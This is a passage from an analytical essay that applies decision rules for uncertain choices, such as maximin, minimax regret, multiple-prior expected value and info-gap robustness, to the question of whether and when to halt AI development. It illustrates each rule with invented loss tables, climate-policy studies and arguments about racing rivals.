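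A more practical way is to make the halt easy to lift. In the earlier variation where the authority ends the halt soon after learning the alarm was false, halting loses only 6 in that state. Waiting would then save just 2, so the decision maker could say that little was at stake above the guaranteed minimum.

Continuing clearly has an unacceptable possible outcome, and so does waiting, because a late halt might fail. But the argument also requires the worst outcome of a halt to be acceptable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parallel argument by McKinnon about climate catastrophe, in which the worst result of acting is "Unnecessary Expenditure" and the worst result of not acting is "Methane Nightmare". That comparison is easy because the precaution can at worst waste money. Many opponents of an AI halt think it could do far more damage.

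It is also debatable how realistic an outcome has to be. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Resnik counts a threat as plausible if scientific considerations such as precedent, analogy and coherence support it, even if one thinks it almost impossible. A catastrophic takeoff passes that test, but so do many other disasters, including some that a halt might cause. Applying a stricter test would require some idea of how likely each outcome is. As Sunstein points out, anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already made a judgment about its probability.

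Past uses of the argument also give reason for caution. Gardiner applied it to genetically modified crops, and Jon Elster applied similar reasoning to nuclear power. Sunstein considers both examples badly out of date. In each case the reasoning may have been valid, but the author misjudged the danger or what society would give up by avoiding it. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions even about the environmental cases.

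### Improbable disasters

Harsanyi rejected maximin because it bases a choice entirely on the worst possible outcomes, even when they are very unlikely. He imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that starts the next day. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. Death is worse than a bad job, so maximin requires staying, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. Someone who always followed maximin could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

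He concludes that maximin violates a continuity requirement, because it selects the same option even as the probability of disaster shrinks towards zero. In the three-option example, if the chance of a dangerous takeoff were one in a million, the expected loss from continuing would be 0.0001, but maximin would still select a certain loss of 20 to avoid that risk.

Defenders of maximin can reply that air travel is a bad test. Airlines have long safety records, so the traveller faces a known risk, and Rawls recommended the rule only where reliable probabilities are missing. Sunstein accepts a similar reply to the charge that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. Refusing a gamble when the odds are unknown does not show the absurd risk aversion that refusing it at known odds of a million to one would. But he concedes that the charge is stronger when the uncertainty is bounded. If the chance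 of a terrible outcome is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, not knowing the exact figure hardly justifies treating the outcome as certain.

The reply is fair, but its force depends on the upper end of the range. Someone who can exclude any chance of a dangerous takeoff above 1 percent is much closer to the position of Harsanyi's traveller than someone who thinks the chance could be as high as 60 percent.

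Harsanyi also claimed that maximin is sensible only when the option it selects has an expected utility about as high as the best option's. By this standard, maximin does fairly well in the three-option example if the danger is 40 percent likely, since halting has an expected loss of 20 and waiting one of 16.4. It does badly if the danger is 10 percent likely, since waiting then has an expected loss of only 7.1. But applying this test requires knowing the probability of the danger, and people considered maximin because they didn't know it.

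Bayesians will still object that every choice implies a probability. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors' choices also imply probabilities, yet the dogs can still face real uncertainty.

Martin Peterson gave a more formal argument that precise versions of the precautionary principle contradict other reasonable conditions on choice. Defenders objected that he had assumed too much information, such as which outcomes are more likely than others. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) extends his results to deep uncertainty and to values that cannot be compared on a single scale. This weakens the defenders' objection, though someone confident in the principle could give up one of the other conditions instead.

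### Maximin in regulation

Sunstein suggests that a regulator who lacks probabilities can still decide whether to follow maximin by asking how much worse one option's worst case is than another's, and what society would lose by avoiding it. For example, a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. A regulator following maximin would ban it, but a country that can easily absorb a $10 million loss has no good reason to. If the difference between the worst cases were a matter of life and death, the argument for maximin would be much stronger.

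This comparison requires rough magnitudes, so it uses more information than maximin does. It also separates the case for doing something from the case for halting now, which the maximin verdict combines. Compared with continuing, halting now reduces the worst loss by 80 and gives up 20 in a false alarm. Compared with waiting, it reduces the worst loss by only 15 and gives up 16. Sunstein's test therefore counts heavily against continuing but barely distinguishes halting from waiting.

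He also points out that governments face many potential catastrophes at once. Suppose a society faces a thousand potential catastrophes of unknown probability, along with less severe but still very bad hazards that are up to 90 percent likely. If eliminating each one is expensive, maximin could exhaust the budget on the first potential catastrophe and leave nothing for the likely harms. A halt on AI would similarly compete with measures against pandemics and war. The objection would matter less if the halt were cheap, or if a takeoff were much more credible than most of the other potential catastrophes.

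Sunstein finds some support for a compromise in experiments by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, who asked people to choose principles for distributing goods. Most participants preferred to maximize the average subject to a guaranteed minimum, rather than maximize either the average alone or the position of the worst-off. An official considering a halt could similarly exclude every option whose worst loss exceeds some limit, say 50, and then compare the rest by expected value. That limit would rule out continuing, and the choice between halting and waiting would depend on whether the danger was more than 51.6 percent likely.

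On AI, Sunstein is more cautious than his criticisms might suggest. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when the chance of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he names AI among the examples. He accepts that society may then take too many precautions. But he does not say that waiting would be imprudent in an AI takeoff, and the choice between halting and waiting depends on whether it would be.

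### When a halt could be the worst option

So far the worst that a halt could do was lose 20. Suppose there is a third possible state, in which a halt hands the lead to a reckless rival who goes on to build a dangerous system. Again the numbers are only illustrative:

| Option | Dangerous takeoff | False alarm | Reckless rival | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt now | 20 | 20 | 120 | 120 |
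| Prepare and wait | 35 | 4 | 60 | 60 |
| Continue | 100 | 0 | 30 | 100 |

In the rival state, halting loses 120, because society bears the loss from its own halt and suffers the catastrophe anyway. Continuing loses 30, assuming the more careful developer stays ahead but competition still does some harm. The loss from waiting is between the two. Halting now has the worst possible outcome of any option, and adding the rival state changes the maximin choice from halting to waiting, whether or not that state is likely.

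Describing the states in more detail can change the result again. The loss of 35 from waiting is an average over late halts that work and late halts that fail. If these are separate states, waiting loses 20 in one and 120 in the other. Halting and waiting then both have a worst loss of 120, so continuing, with a worst loss of 100, is the maximin choice. This is odd for a rule that people associate with caution, and it depends on the small difference between the losses from a catastrophe after a halt and a catastrophe without one.

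The encyclopedia discusses a similar objection by Sunstein, who argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids both acting and not acting, because each carries some risk. Defenders reply that the principle concerns only severe dangers, and that regulating and not regulating are rarely equally dangerous. Asbestos is a good example, because banning it sooner could not have caused a disaster on the same scale. A halt on AI is a harder case, since each side believes the other's policy could end in catastrophe.

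The most common argument against a halt is that rivals would gain an advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba had recently announced plans for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

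Roussel and colleagues reply with a game between two countries, each of which either pauses or races. Pausing is safe in itself, but racing carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that harms both. Four quantities determine what each country should do: the gap in capability between them, the advantage of winning, the loss from uncontrolled superintelligence, and uncertainty about what it takes to build it. If the loss is high enough compared with the rest, pausing is in each country's own interest, even if the other races. The smaller the advantage of winning, the smaller the loss needs to be for this to hold.

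At lower levels of loss, the model has three other outcomes. Both countries may race, especially if they are almost level. Both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat. Or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. This last outcome is the rival state in the table.

Under some conditions in the model, a rival would not keep racing. Advocates of a halt can try to bring those conditions about, but the model is not evidence that they hold. Roussel and colleagues say that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, although they think it is growing as governments and the public become more worried. They also acknowledge that a moratorium both countries wanted could fail for lack of ways to verify it. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

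None of this changes the maximin choice, because the rule treats an unlikely rival the same as a probable one. Advocates of a halt would have to rule out the rival state altogether or make it less harmful. If inspections exposed a rival early enough to bring the loss from halting in that state below 60, maximin would again favor halting, provided the loss from waiting stayed at 60, as in the table. Under this rule, safeguards that work even when the other side cheats are therefore worth more than reassurance that it probably won't.

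Opponents also fear a halt that never ends, a possibility Bostrom raises in his case against long delay. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power that became part of a complete phase-out. An AI halt might also become permanent, since nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe. If the cost of training AI kept falling, enforcing the halt for decades might require surveillance of everyone with a computer, and the state that carried it out could itself become a catastrophe.

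Advocates can point to moratoriums that ended quickly, such as the one biologists adopted in 1974 on recombinant DNA research. They can also specify in advance what would end the halt. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which Roussel and colleagues quote, would lift its prohibition once there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely. Scientists may never agree on this, so a fixed expiry date would be a stronger safeguard.

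Another answer is that a later generation could lift a ban but could not reverse extinction. This is a good reason to rank a permanent halt as less bad than the catastrophe, but that ranking is not enough for maximin to favor halting. In the original two-state table, waiting has a worst loss of 35, and the catastrophe has a loss of 100. If waiting avoided the risk of a permanent halt, maximin would reject halting once the loss from permanence exceeded 35. But a late halt could also become permanent, which would remove some of waiting's advantage.

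### The worst expected value over a set of priors

A milder version of maximin applies the worst-case test to probabilities instead of outcomes. The decision maker names a set of priors, works out each option's expected value under every prior in the set, and judges the option by the lowest of these values. In symbols, with *C* now standing for the set of priors and P(s) for the probability that a prior gives to state *s*, the rule picks the option *c* with the largest value of

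min Σ P(s) w(c, s), taken over all P in *C*

The rule is ordinary maximin if the set contains every possible prior, including certainty of the worst state, and expected value maximization if the set contains only one.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if they followed this rule. One condition, a weaker form of a standard axiom of expected utility, is that mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, should not reverse the preference between them. Another, *uncertainty aversion*, is that someone who is indifferent between two options should like a random mixture of them at least as much. Suppose an urn holds blue and green balls in unknown proportions, and a person doesn't mind which colour they bet on. Tossing a coin to choose the colour protects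 them against not knowing the proportions, because it gives them an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

In the three-option example, each prior is a value of *p*, the probability that the takeoff is dangerous. The rule chooses the option with the lowest figure in each row:

| Range for p | Worst expected loss: halt now | Prepare and wait | Continue | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100% | 20 | 35 | 100 | Halt now |
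| 2 to 60% | 20 | 22.6 | 60 | Halt now |
| 2 to 50% | 20 | 19.5 | 50 | Prepare and wait |
| 2 to 30% | 20 | 13.3 | 30 | Prepare and wait |
| 2 to 5% | 20 | 5.55 | 5 | Continue |

The decision switches at the same probabilities as before, 51.6 and 5.8 percent, but these thresholds now apply to the highest probability in the range. When the range narrows to a single number, the rule gives the same result as expected value. The halt-date model works in the same way if the decision maker fixes the date at the outset. Suppose the true hazard could be anything up to twice the estimate, and so might start at 2 percent and rise by two percentage points a month. Under the rule, the halt then comes after two months instead of four, because by the third month the hazard could exceed the 5 percent limit.

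This version also answers Harsanyi better, since a disaster that is very unlikely under every prior has little influence on the choice. Under ordinary maximin, the mere possibility of a reckless rival was enough to rule out a halt. Now let *q* be the probability of that state. The expected loss is 20 + 100q from halting and 4 + 31p + 56q from waiting. If the set of priors includes every combination of *p* up to 60 percent and *q* up to some limit, the rule still favors halting as long as that limit is below about 6 percent.

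The theorem does not determine which priors an official should include. The set that Gilboa and Schmeidler derive describes a person's preferences, so a nervous person and a calm one can have different sets given the same evidence and both satisfy the conditions. For a public decision, somebody has to decide which estimates the evidence excludes. In the two-state example only the highest estimate counts, so evidence that raised the lowest from 2 to 40 percent would not change the decision, but a single adviser whose estimate of 60 percent nobody can refute could bring about a halt.

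## Minimax regret: limiting the cost of being wrong

Judging options only by their worst outcomes ignores what the safe option gives up. Leonard Savage objected to this pessimism in a 1951 review of Wald's book and suggested judging each option by how far it could fall short of the best available choice. That shortfall is called *regret*. It is measured in the same units as the payoffs and does not depend on how anyone feels afterwards.

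In the notation of Dominitz and Manski, the regret of option *c* in state *s* is

max w(d, s) − w(c, s), with the maximum taken over all options *d*

and minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret over all states is smallest.

### Regret in the three-option example

If the takeoff is dangerous, halting now is the best option and loses 20, so each option's regret is its loss minus 20. In a false alarm, continuing is best and loses nothing, so each option's regret equals its loss.

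| Option | Regret if the takeoff is dangerous | Regret in a false alarm | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt now | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Prepare and wait | 15 | 4 | 15 |
| Continue | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Minimax regret selects preparing and waiting. In hindsight that option is never the best, but its loss is never more than 15 above the best option's. Maximin selected halting because the worst loss from halting is 20, compared with 35 from waiting. But a dangerous takeoff causes a loss of at least 20 under every option, so only 15 of the 35 comes from having waited.

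The two rules also differ in how they treat losses that no option can prevent. Suppose a recession would add 50 to the loss from every option if the alarm turned out to be false. The worst losses would then be 70 for halting, 54 for waiting and 100 for continuing. The maximin choice would change from halting to waiting, which is odd because the decision has no effect on the recession. The regrets would stay the same, since the 50 cancels out.

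Unlike maximin, minimax regret requires the decision maker to measure losses as well as rank them, so people who disagree about how bad the catastrophe would be may choose differently.

An option's largest regret also limits how far its expected loss can exceed that of the best option, whatever the true probability of danger. The limit is 15 for waiting, 20 for halting and 80 for continuing. At a probability of 90 percent, for example, waiting has an expected loss of 31.9 and halting 20, a gap of 11.9. Dominitz and Manski describe largest regret as an option's greatest distance from the optimum and find this appealing, though they regard expected value and maximin as reasonable too.

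The choice between halting and waiting closely resembles one that doctors face. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) describes a doctor choosing between aggressive treatment and surveillance for a patient at risk of illness. Treatment may cause needless side effects, surveillance may let the illness develop, and a good choice depends on the relative size of the two harms. Manski criticises a common practice in medical research that leaves out this comparison. Researchers recommend keeping the standard treatment unless a trial rejects the hypothesis that the new one has the same average effect. A government that allowed AI development to continue until somebody proved it dangerous would similarly be acting on one hypothesis by default, without asking what happens if it is false.

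### When the rule halts

The verdict in favour of waiting depends on three numbers. Let H be the loss from a halt, L the loss from the catastrophe, and f the chance that a late halt fails. If the takeoff is dangerous, halting now loses H and waiting loses H + fL, so the regret of waiting is fL. In a false alarm, the regret of halting is H. As long as the preparations cost less than a halt and continuing has a much larger regret than either, the rule waits if

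fL < H

With the numbers in the example, it waits if late halts fail less than 20 percent of the time. The example assumes 15 percent.

This condition does not include the probability that the takeoff is dangerous, so the size of the catastrophe strongly affects the result. If L is 1,000 instead of 100, waiting is acceptable only if late halts fail less than 2 percent of the time. If L is 100,000, the limit is 0.02 percent. Nobody could honestly promise that a late halt would be that reliable. At existential stakes, minimax regret therefore favors halting, as maximin does, and Harsanyi's objection applies to both. His traveller would still refuse to fly to Chicago, because he would lose far more by dying in a crash than by missing a good job.

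This changes if halting has downsides on a similar scale. Suppose a halt might become permanent, and that would be a fifth as bad as the catastrophe. H then grows in proportion to L, so the limit on f stays at 20 percent however large the stakes are.

The reckless rival has a similar effect. In the earlier three-state table, the largest regrets are 90 for halting, 30 for waiting and 80 for continuing, so waiting minimizes the largest regret. One can treat the loss of 60 from waiting in the rival state as 30 from competition plus a 30 percent chance of the catastrophe. If the catastrophe's loss then rises to 1,000, the largest regrets become 990 for halting, 300 for waiting and 980 for continuing, and the rule still favors waiting. Under this rule, existential stakes therefore support a halt only if a halt could not itself contribute to a disaster of the same size.

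The original table also makes waiting look better than it should if nobody knows f, the rate at which late halts fail. When the parties disagree about f, the rule uses the highest estimate they cannot rule out. If they cannot rule out certain failure, waiting has a regret of 100 and the rule selects halting. An official who wants to wait would need evidence that keeps the highest credible failure rate below 20 percent, for instance from exercises in which inspectors actually shut down data centres.

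Making a halt easier to lift, by contrast, weakens the case for waiting. If the authority ends the halt soon after learning that the alarm was false, the regret of halting falls from 20 to 6. Waiting still has a regret of 15, so the rule favors halting. It would favor waiting only if late halts failed less than 6 percent of the time.

### An unknown point of no return

In the halt-date model, someone who knew when the point of no return would come would halt just before it. With the model's invented numbers, halting too early therefore has a regret of 5 for each month of safe development given up. Halting too late has a regret of 100, the loss from the catastrophe, because the benefits up to the point of no return are the same as with a perfectly timed halt.

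Suppose the point of no return will come sometime in the next 12 months. An immediate halt gives up at most 12 months of benefits, so its largest regret is 60. Any later halt might come after the point of no return, which would mean a regret of 100, so minimax regret favors halting now.

If the range is 30 months, an immediate halt could give up benefits worth 150, which is more than the loss from the catastrophe. Halting after five months has a largest regret of 125. From month 10 onward, the remaining benefits are worth at most 100, so halting at any date from then on has a largest regret of 100.

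This leaves the authority with a tie between month 10 and month 29, even though the catastrophe would come first in many more cases with a halt in month 29. Dominance rules out never halting, since halting in month 10 does at least as well whenever the point of no return comes and sometimes better, but it does not rank the tied dates. Month 10 seems the natural choice because it leaves the fewest cases in which the catastrophe comes first.

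More generally, the choice under the rule depends on whether the uncertain period is shorter or longer than L/c, where c is the value of a month of development. In the example, L/c is 20 months. If everyone agreed that the first 12 of the 30 months were safe, only 18 months would remain uncertain. Halting at the end of the safe period would then have a largest regret of 90, and the rule would favor it. If the catastrophe's loss were 1,000, L/c would be 200 months, and the rule would favor halting at the start of any uncertain period shorter than about 17 years.

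Maximin depends only on the earliest possible point of no return, but minimax regret also depends on the latest, because an early halt gives up more if the point of no return is distant. Someone who wants to delay a halt can therefore help their case by insisting that the danger might be decades away. Decision makers who disregard credible information and allow for an unrealistically wide range of states are called "nihilist" by Dominitz and Manski, who warn that a range too wide or too narrow for the evidence distorts the largest regret.

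### Leaving the date to chance

An authority can lower its largest expected regret by choosing at random. In the three-option example, it could halt now with probability 11/31 (about 35 percent) and otherwise prepare and wait. Its expected regret would then be about 9.7 in both states, compared with a largest regret of 15 if it chose to prepare and wait without randomizing.

The same idea works for the halting date. Let F(t) be the chance that the authority has halted by month t, according to a lottery that it sets up at the start, and let M be the last month in which the point of no return could come. If the point of no return comes in month s, the expected regret is

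R(s) = c ∫₀ˢ F(t) dt + L[1 − F(s)]

The first term is the benefit given up in months when a halt is already in force. The second is the loss from the catastrophe, multiplied by the chance that the authority has not yet imposed a halt.

A lottery that protects equally against every possible date must keep R(s) constant. Its derivative, cF(s) − LF′(s), must then be zero, so F grows at the rate c/L. Since the authority must have halted by month M, F(M) = 1, and the solution is

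F(t) = exp(−c(M − t)/L)

With a range of 30 months, the authority has a 22 percent chance of halting immediately. The chance that it has halted rises to 37 percent by month 10, 61 percent by month 20 and 100 percent by month 30. The expected regret is L(1 − exp(−cM/L)), or about 78, no matter when the point of no return comes.

| Plan | Largest regret, 12-month range | Largest regret, 30-month range |
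|---|---|---|
| Halt now | 60 | 150 |
| Halt after 5 months | 100 | 125 |
| Halt after 10 months | 100 | 100 |
| Lottery over dates (expected regret) | 45 | 78 |

No other plan can guarantee less regret. Suppose the hazard is a constant 5 percent a month, the limit at which another month of development has an expected gain of zero. Suppose also that the point of no return comes at month 30 if it has not come earlier. Then every halting date before month 30 has the same expected regret, about 78, and so does every lottery over those dates.

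At higher stakes, the lottery differs little from a fixed rule. If the catastrophe's loss is 1,000 and the range is still 30 months, the authority halts immediately with 86 percent probability.

A government would find such a lottery hard to defend. Once it has drawn a date, it faces the full regret of that date, because the reduction from 100 to 78 is only an average over the possible draws. If the government continued because of the draw and a catastrophe followed, few people would accept the average as an excuse. The government might also draw again if it disliked the result, which the calculation assumes it will not do. One practical advantage of a random date is that developers could not rush to finish a dangerous system just before an announced deadline.

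### Partial halts

Manski has suggested a way to get similar protection without drawing lots. A health planner who does not know which of two treatments is better can give each to a share of the patients. These shares replace the probabilities in a lottery. If the planner cares about the average result, this *diversification* is guaranteed to reduce the largest regret, and it also produces evidence about which treatment works better.

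An equivalent policy for AI would halt about 35 percent of laboratories and let the rest continue while the authority prepares. If the harm from a dangerous takeoff were proportional to the number of laboratories still working, the policy would limit regret to about 9.7, the same limit as the lottery.

But the harm is probably not proportional, because a single laboratory could cause a catastrophe. In the extreme case, halting a third of the laboratories would not reduce the danger at all. Waiting would then dominate the partial halt, because both would lose 35 in a dangerous takeoff, but in a false alarm the partial halt would lose 9.7 and waiting would lose 4.

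Slowing every laboratory down avoids the problem of one laboratory carrying on, but it is also a poor substitute for the lottery. If the point of no return depends on how capable AI systems are, 20 months at half speed produce the same capabilities, benefits and danger as 10 months at full speed. The extra 10 months are valuable only if people use them to gather evidence or improve safety. If the point of no return depends instead on what a rival does, the slowdown gives up benefits without changing when that point arrives.

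Diversification works better for harms that stay separate, such as accidents in particular industries. An authority could allow advanced AI in some sectors and keep it out of others, much as the planner does in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. For a single catastrophe that affects everyone, the case for a slowdown has to rest on what people do with the extra time.

### Climate policy under minimax regret

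Economists have applied the rule in most detail to climate change, where governments also have to act before experts agree. In *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio proposed it as an alternative to averaging the forecasts of different climate models. Minimax regret does not require weighting the models, which is an advantage because no one has found a generally reliable way to improve on the equal weights that climate scientists often use.

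That first study treated only the climate model as uncertain. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) added uncertainty about the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a planner marks down future costs and benefits. This uncertainty is partly factual, because the right rate depends on how much richer people will become, and partly ethical. On the ethical question, William Nordhaus marked down the welfare of later generations by 3 percent a year and favoured modest policies, while Nicholas Stern used 0.1 percent and favoured rapid cuts in emissions.

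The study combined six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 percent, which gave 42 states. The most sensitive model predicts about 55 percent more warming per tonne of carbon than the least sensitive. For each state, the economists worked out the path of emission cuts that would minimise the combined cost of the cuts and of climate damage. They added a policy of doing nothing, for 43 policies in all, and computed the regret of every policy in every state. They repeated this for nine combinations of assumptions about how expensive cuts and damage would be.

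In all nine cases, the rule selected a policy designed for a discount rate of 2 percent and based on one of the three most sensitive climate models, though not always the same one. Even if the most sensitive model was correct, peak warming under the selected policy stayed below 2°C in seven cases. In the other two, which had the most expensive emission cuts, it reached about 2.2 and 2.7°C.

The rule favours low discount rates because the two possible mistakes differ so much in size. With one set of assumptions and a discount rate of 5 percent, climate change costs 0.51 percent of the present value of future world output under the best policy and 0.79 percent with no policy. At 1 percent, it costs 3.5 percent under the best policy and 42 percent with no policy. Doing nothing therefore adds about 0.28 percentage points to the loss if the high rate is right and about 38.5 points if the low rate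 is right.

A decision on halting AI involves the same mixture of factual and ethical disagreement. Some people count only those now alive, as Bostrom does in his models, and others give great weight to future generations. One could include each view as a separate state, as DeCanio and colleagues did with discount rates. But the states with the largest numbers would then have the most influence, and counting trillions of future people would produce regrets so large that the other views would hardly matter. The climate study has a milder form of this problem, since a low discount rate gives distant costs more weight and so increases the regrets.

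The climate planner also commits to a whole path at the outset and never revises it. That is a serious limitation for deciding when to halt AI acceleration, because new evidence arrives every few months and may change which plan minimises regret.

### Groups whose members disagree

In his 1954 book, Savage described how minimax regret could help a group whose members value outcomes in the same way but assign them different probabilities. Each member estimates how much the group would lose by choosing each option instead of that member's preferred one. The group then picks the option for which the largest of these estimated losses is smallest, to avoid making anyone accept what they consider a serious mistake.

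Suppose one official in the three-option example puts the probability that the takeoff is dangerous at 2 percent, and another puts it at 60 percent. The first would continue and the second would halt.

| Option | Sacrifice at 2 percent | Sacrifice at 60 percent | Largest sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt now | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Prepare and wait | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Continue | 0 | 40 | 40 |

If they wait, each official gives up only about 2.6 by their own estimate. Under the rule that minimizes the worst expected loss over a set of priors, they would halt, because that rule depends only on the higher estimate. Savage's version uses both officials' estimates, which is probably the best argument for minimax regret when people disagree widely and somebody must still act.

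DeCanio and colleagues make a similar argument for climate policy. They suggest that calculating regrets could help build consensus, because people with different values could see how far each policy falls short by their own standards. They compare this with Rawls's use of maximin, which also limits the harm to whoever fares worst, though Rawls applied it to the distribution of income.

The method works only if people report their estimates honestly, because an official who wants a halt can get one by exaggerating the danger. Suppose one official puts the probability of danger at 10 percent and the other puts it at 60 percent. The first official's regret from halting would be 12.9 and the second's regret from waiting would be 2.6, so the group waits. If the second official claims to be certain of the danger, their regret from waiting appears to be 15, which is more than 12.9, so the group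 halts.

Savage's assumption that everyone values outcomes the same way is also unrealistic for AI. The official who says 60 percent may also think the catastrophe would be ten times as bad as the other official thinks it would be. The group would then have to agree on a common scale before it could compare sacrifices.

### Options that nobody would choose

The main objection to minimax regret, raised by the statistician Herman Chernoff in 1954, is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the choice among the others.

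Suppose someone adds a permanent ban to the three-option example, again with invented numbers. If the takeoff is dangerous, the ban loses only 10, because companies can plan around a permanent rule instead of keeping staff and equipment ready for a restart. If the alarm is false, it loses 60, because society never gets the benefits.

| Option | Loss if dangerous | Loss in a false alarm | Regret if dangerous | Regret in a false alarm | Largest regret |
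|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt now | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Prepare and wait | 35 | 4 | 25 | 4 | 25 |
| Continue | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Permanent ban | 10 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Adding the ban makes the rule select halting instead of waiting, although it does not select the ban itself. The ban lowers the best attainable loss in a dangerous takeoff from 20 to 10, which raises the regret of every other option in that state by 10. The largest regret of waiting therefore rises from 15 to 25, while that of halting stays at 20 because it occurs in a false alarm.

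An adviser who wanted a halt could therefore put the ban on the list without intending to recommend it. An opponent could respond in kind by proposing a crash programme that gains 10 in a false alarm, compared with continuing, and loses 150 if the takeoff is dangerous. The regret of halting in a false alarm then rises to 30, while the largest regret of waiting stays at 25, so the rule selects waiting again. Under expected value or maximin, neither proposal would change the order of the original three options.

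The earlier condition for waiting also depends on the menu. It assumed that continuing was available, so halting in a false alarm fell 20 short of continuing. If the law required preparations and continuing was no longer possible, halting would fall only 16 short of waiting. The highest acceptable failure rate for late halts would then drop from 20 to 16 percent.

Defenders reply that every rule that works without probabilities has a comparable flaw. Jörg Stoye showed in 2011 which conditions separate the main rules. One is that adding options should not reverse the choice among the existing ones. Another, *independence*, is that combining every option with the same further prospect should not change the choice. Expected value satisfies both. Of the two, maximin violates only independence, which is why a recession that no option could prevent changed the choice it recommends. Minimax regret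 violates only the condition about added options. Someone who wants a complete ranking of options but will not settle on one set of probabilities has to decide which violation is more acceptable.

Manski went further in 2011 and questioned why decision makers should care about consistency across menus. They have to choose from the options they have, and how they would have chosen from another list does not affect the result. If a permanent ban is possible, someone who waits really does fall 25 short of what they could have achieved in a dangerous takeoff.

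This is persuasive when the options are more or less given, as for a doctor with two licensed drugs, but less so for a halt, where officials and lobbyists draw up the list and know how the rule works. One safeguard is to include the best feasible option for every state from the start. DeCanio and colleagues did this by computing the ideal path for each of their 42 states, so adding another path could not have raised the regret of those already on the list. For a halt, the dispute over which options to list would then become a factual one about whether a permanent ban or a crash programme could be carried out and what it would achieve.

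Savage's interpretation also makes the effect less strange. An official convinced of the danger gives up more by agreeing to wait when a ban is possible than when it is not. So it is reasonable for a compromise to move toward that official's position, if the ban is a real possibility.

### Regret as a feeling

In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, criticised decisions based on regret. The summary, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), lists "Choosing a plan that minimises regret rather than maximises impact" as a common mistake. Ord was not talking about Savage's rule, despite the similar wording.

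In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord discusses how people choose projects when they do not know when transformative AI will arrive. His example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have enough influence to be worthwhile. If transformative AI arrived after three and a half years, when the manuscript was finished, the author would feel terrible. Ord thinks people give this prospect too much weight because they are afraid of feeling like "a chump". He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years at about 20 percent, which reduces the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth. That reduction matters little if the project would otherwise achieve ten times as much as a quick one.

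Savage's rule leads to the same conclusion as Ord's here. Suppose the quick project is certain to achieve 1, and the long project achieves 10 if AI arrives late and nothing if it arrives early. The long project's maximum regret is 1, if AI arrives early, and the quick project's is 9, if AI arrives late, so minimax regret selects the long project.

The two approaches favor different projects when the difference between the projects is smaller. If the long project would achieve only 1.5, its largest regret is still 1, while that of the quick project is 0.5, so the rule selects the quick one. With a 20 percent chance of early arrival, the long project still has the higher expected value, at 1.2. Ord's preference for expected value is therefore an objection to the formal rule when people have usable probabilities. The objection is weaker when they cannot agree on any, though Ord would presumably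 reply that rough estimates are enough.

His warning about feelings applies to officials deciding on a halt. People often feel worse about harm they caused by acting than about harm they allowed by doing nothing. An official who orders a halt will also face critics who say the alarm was false, and may never be able to prove them wrong, because the halt prevents the event that would have settled the matter. Both pressures encourage officials to delay a halt. A regret table counts a loss the same whether it follows from acting or from failing to act, so drawing one up may help an official notice when fear of blame is influencing the decision.

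Ord's advice for governments is close to preparing and waiting. He imagines a town near a volcano where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others think it could be ten years or more away. The town should draw up an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and start building earthworks to divert the lava in case it comes later.

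## Info-gap: how wrong an estimate may be before a choice fails

Ord is willing to act on a rough estimate, and *info-gap theory* also starts from one. It measures how wrong the estimate could be before an option stops giving an acceptable result. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, originally developed the theory for engineering problems. His lecture notes *Robustness and Opportuneness* (2018) give the example of a beam that fails if the bending moment in it exceeds a critical value. The designer has an estimate of how the load is spread along the beam, but no probabilities for other loads. The beam's robustness is the largest error in that estimate at which the beam is still certain not to fail.

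### The robustness function

An info-gap analysis has four steps:

1. Make a best estimate, ũ, of whatever is unknown.
2. Surround it with nested sets U(α), where α is the size of the error. U(0) contains only the estimate, and each larger set contains all the smaller ones.
3. State a requirement, such as the largest loss K that the decision maker will accept.
4. For each option *c*, find the largest error at which every value in the set still meets the requirement.

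In symbols, the *info-gap robustness* of an option is

α̂(c, K) = max {α : loss(c, u) ≤ K for every u in U(α)}

An option that breaks the limit even at the best estimate has zero robustness. The decision maker picks the option with the largest robustness. They need no probabilities for the errors, and because there is no largest set, they don't have to name a worst case.

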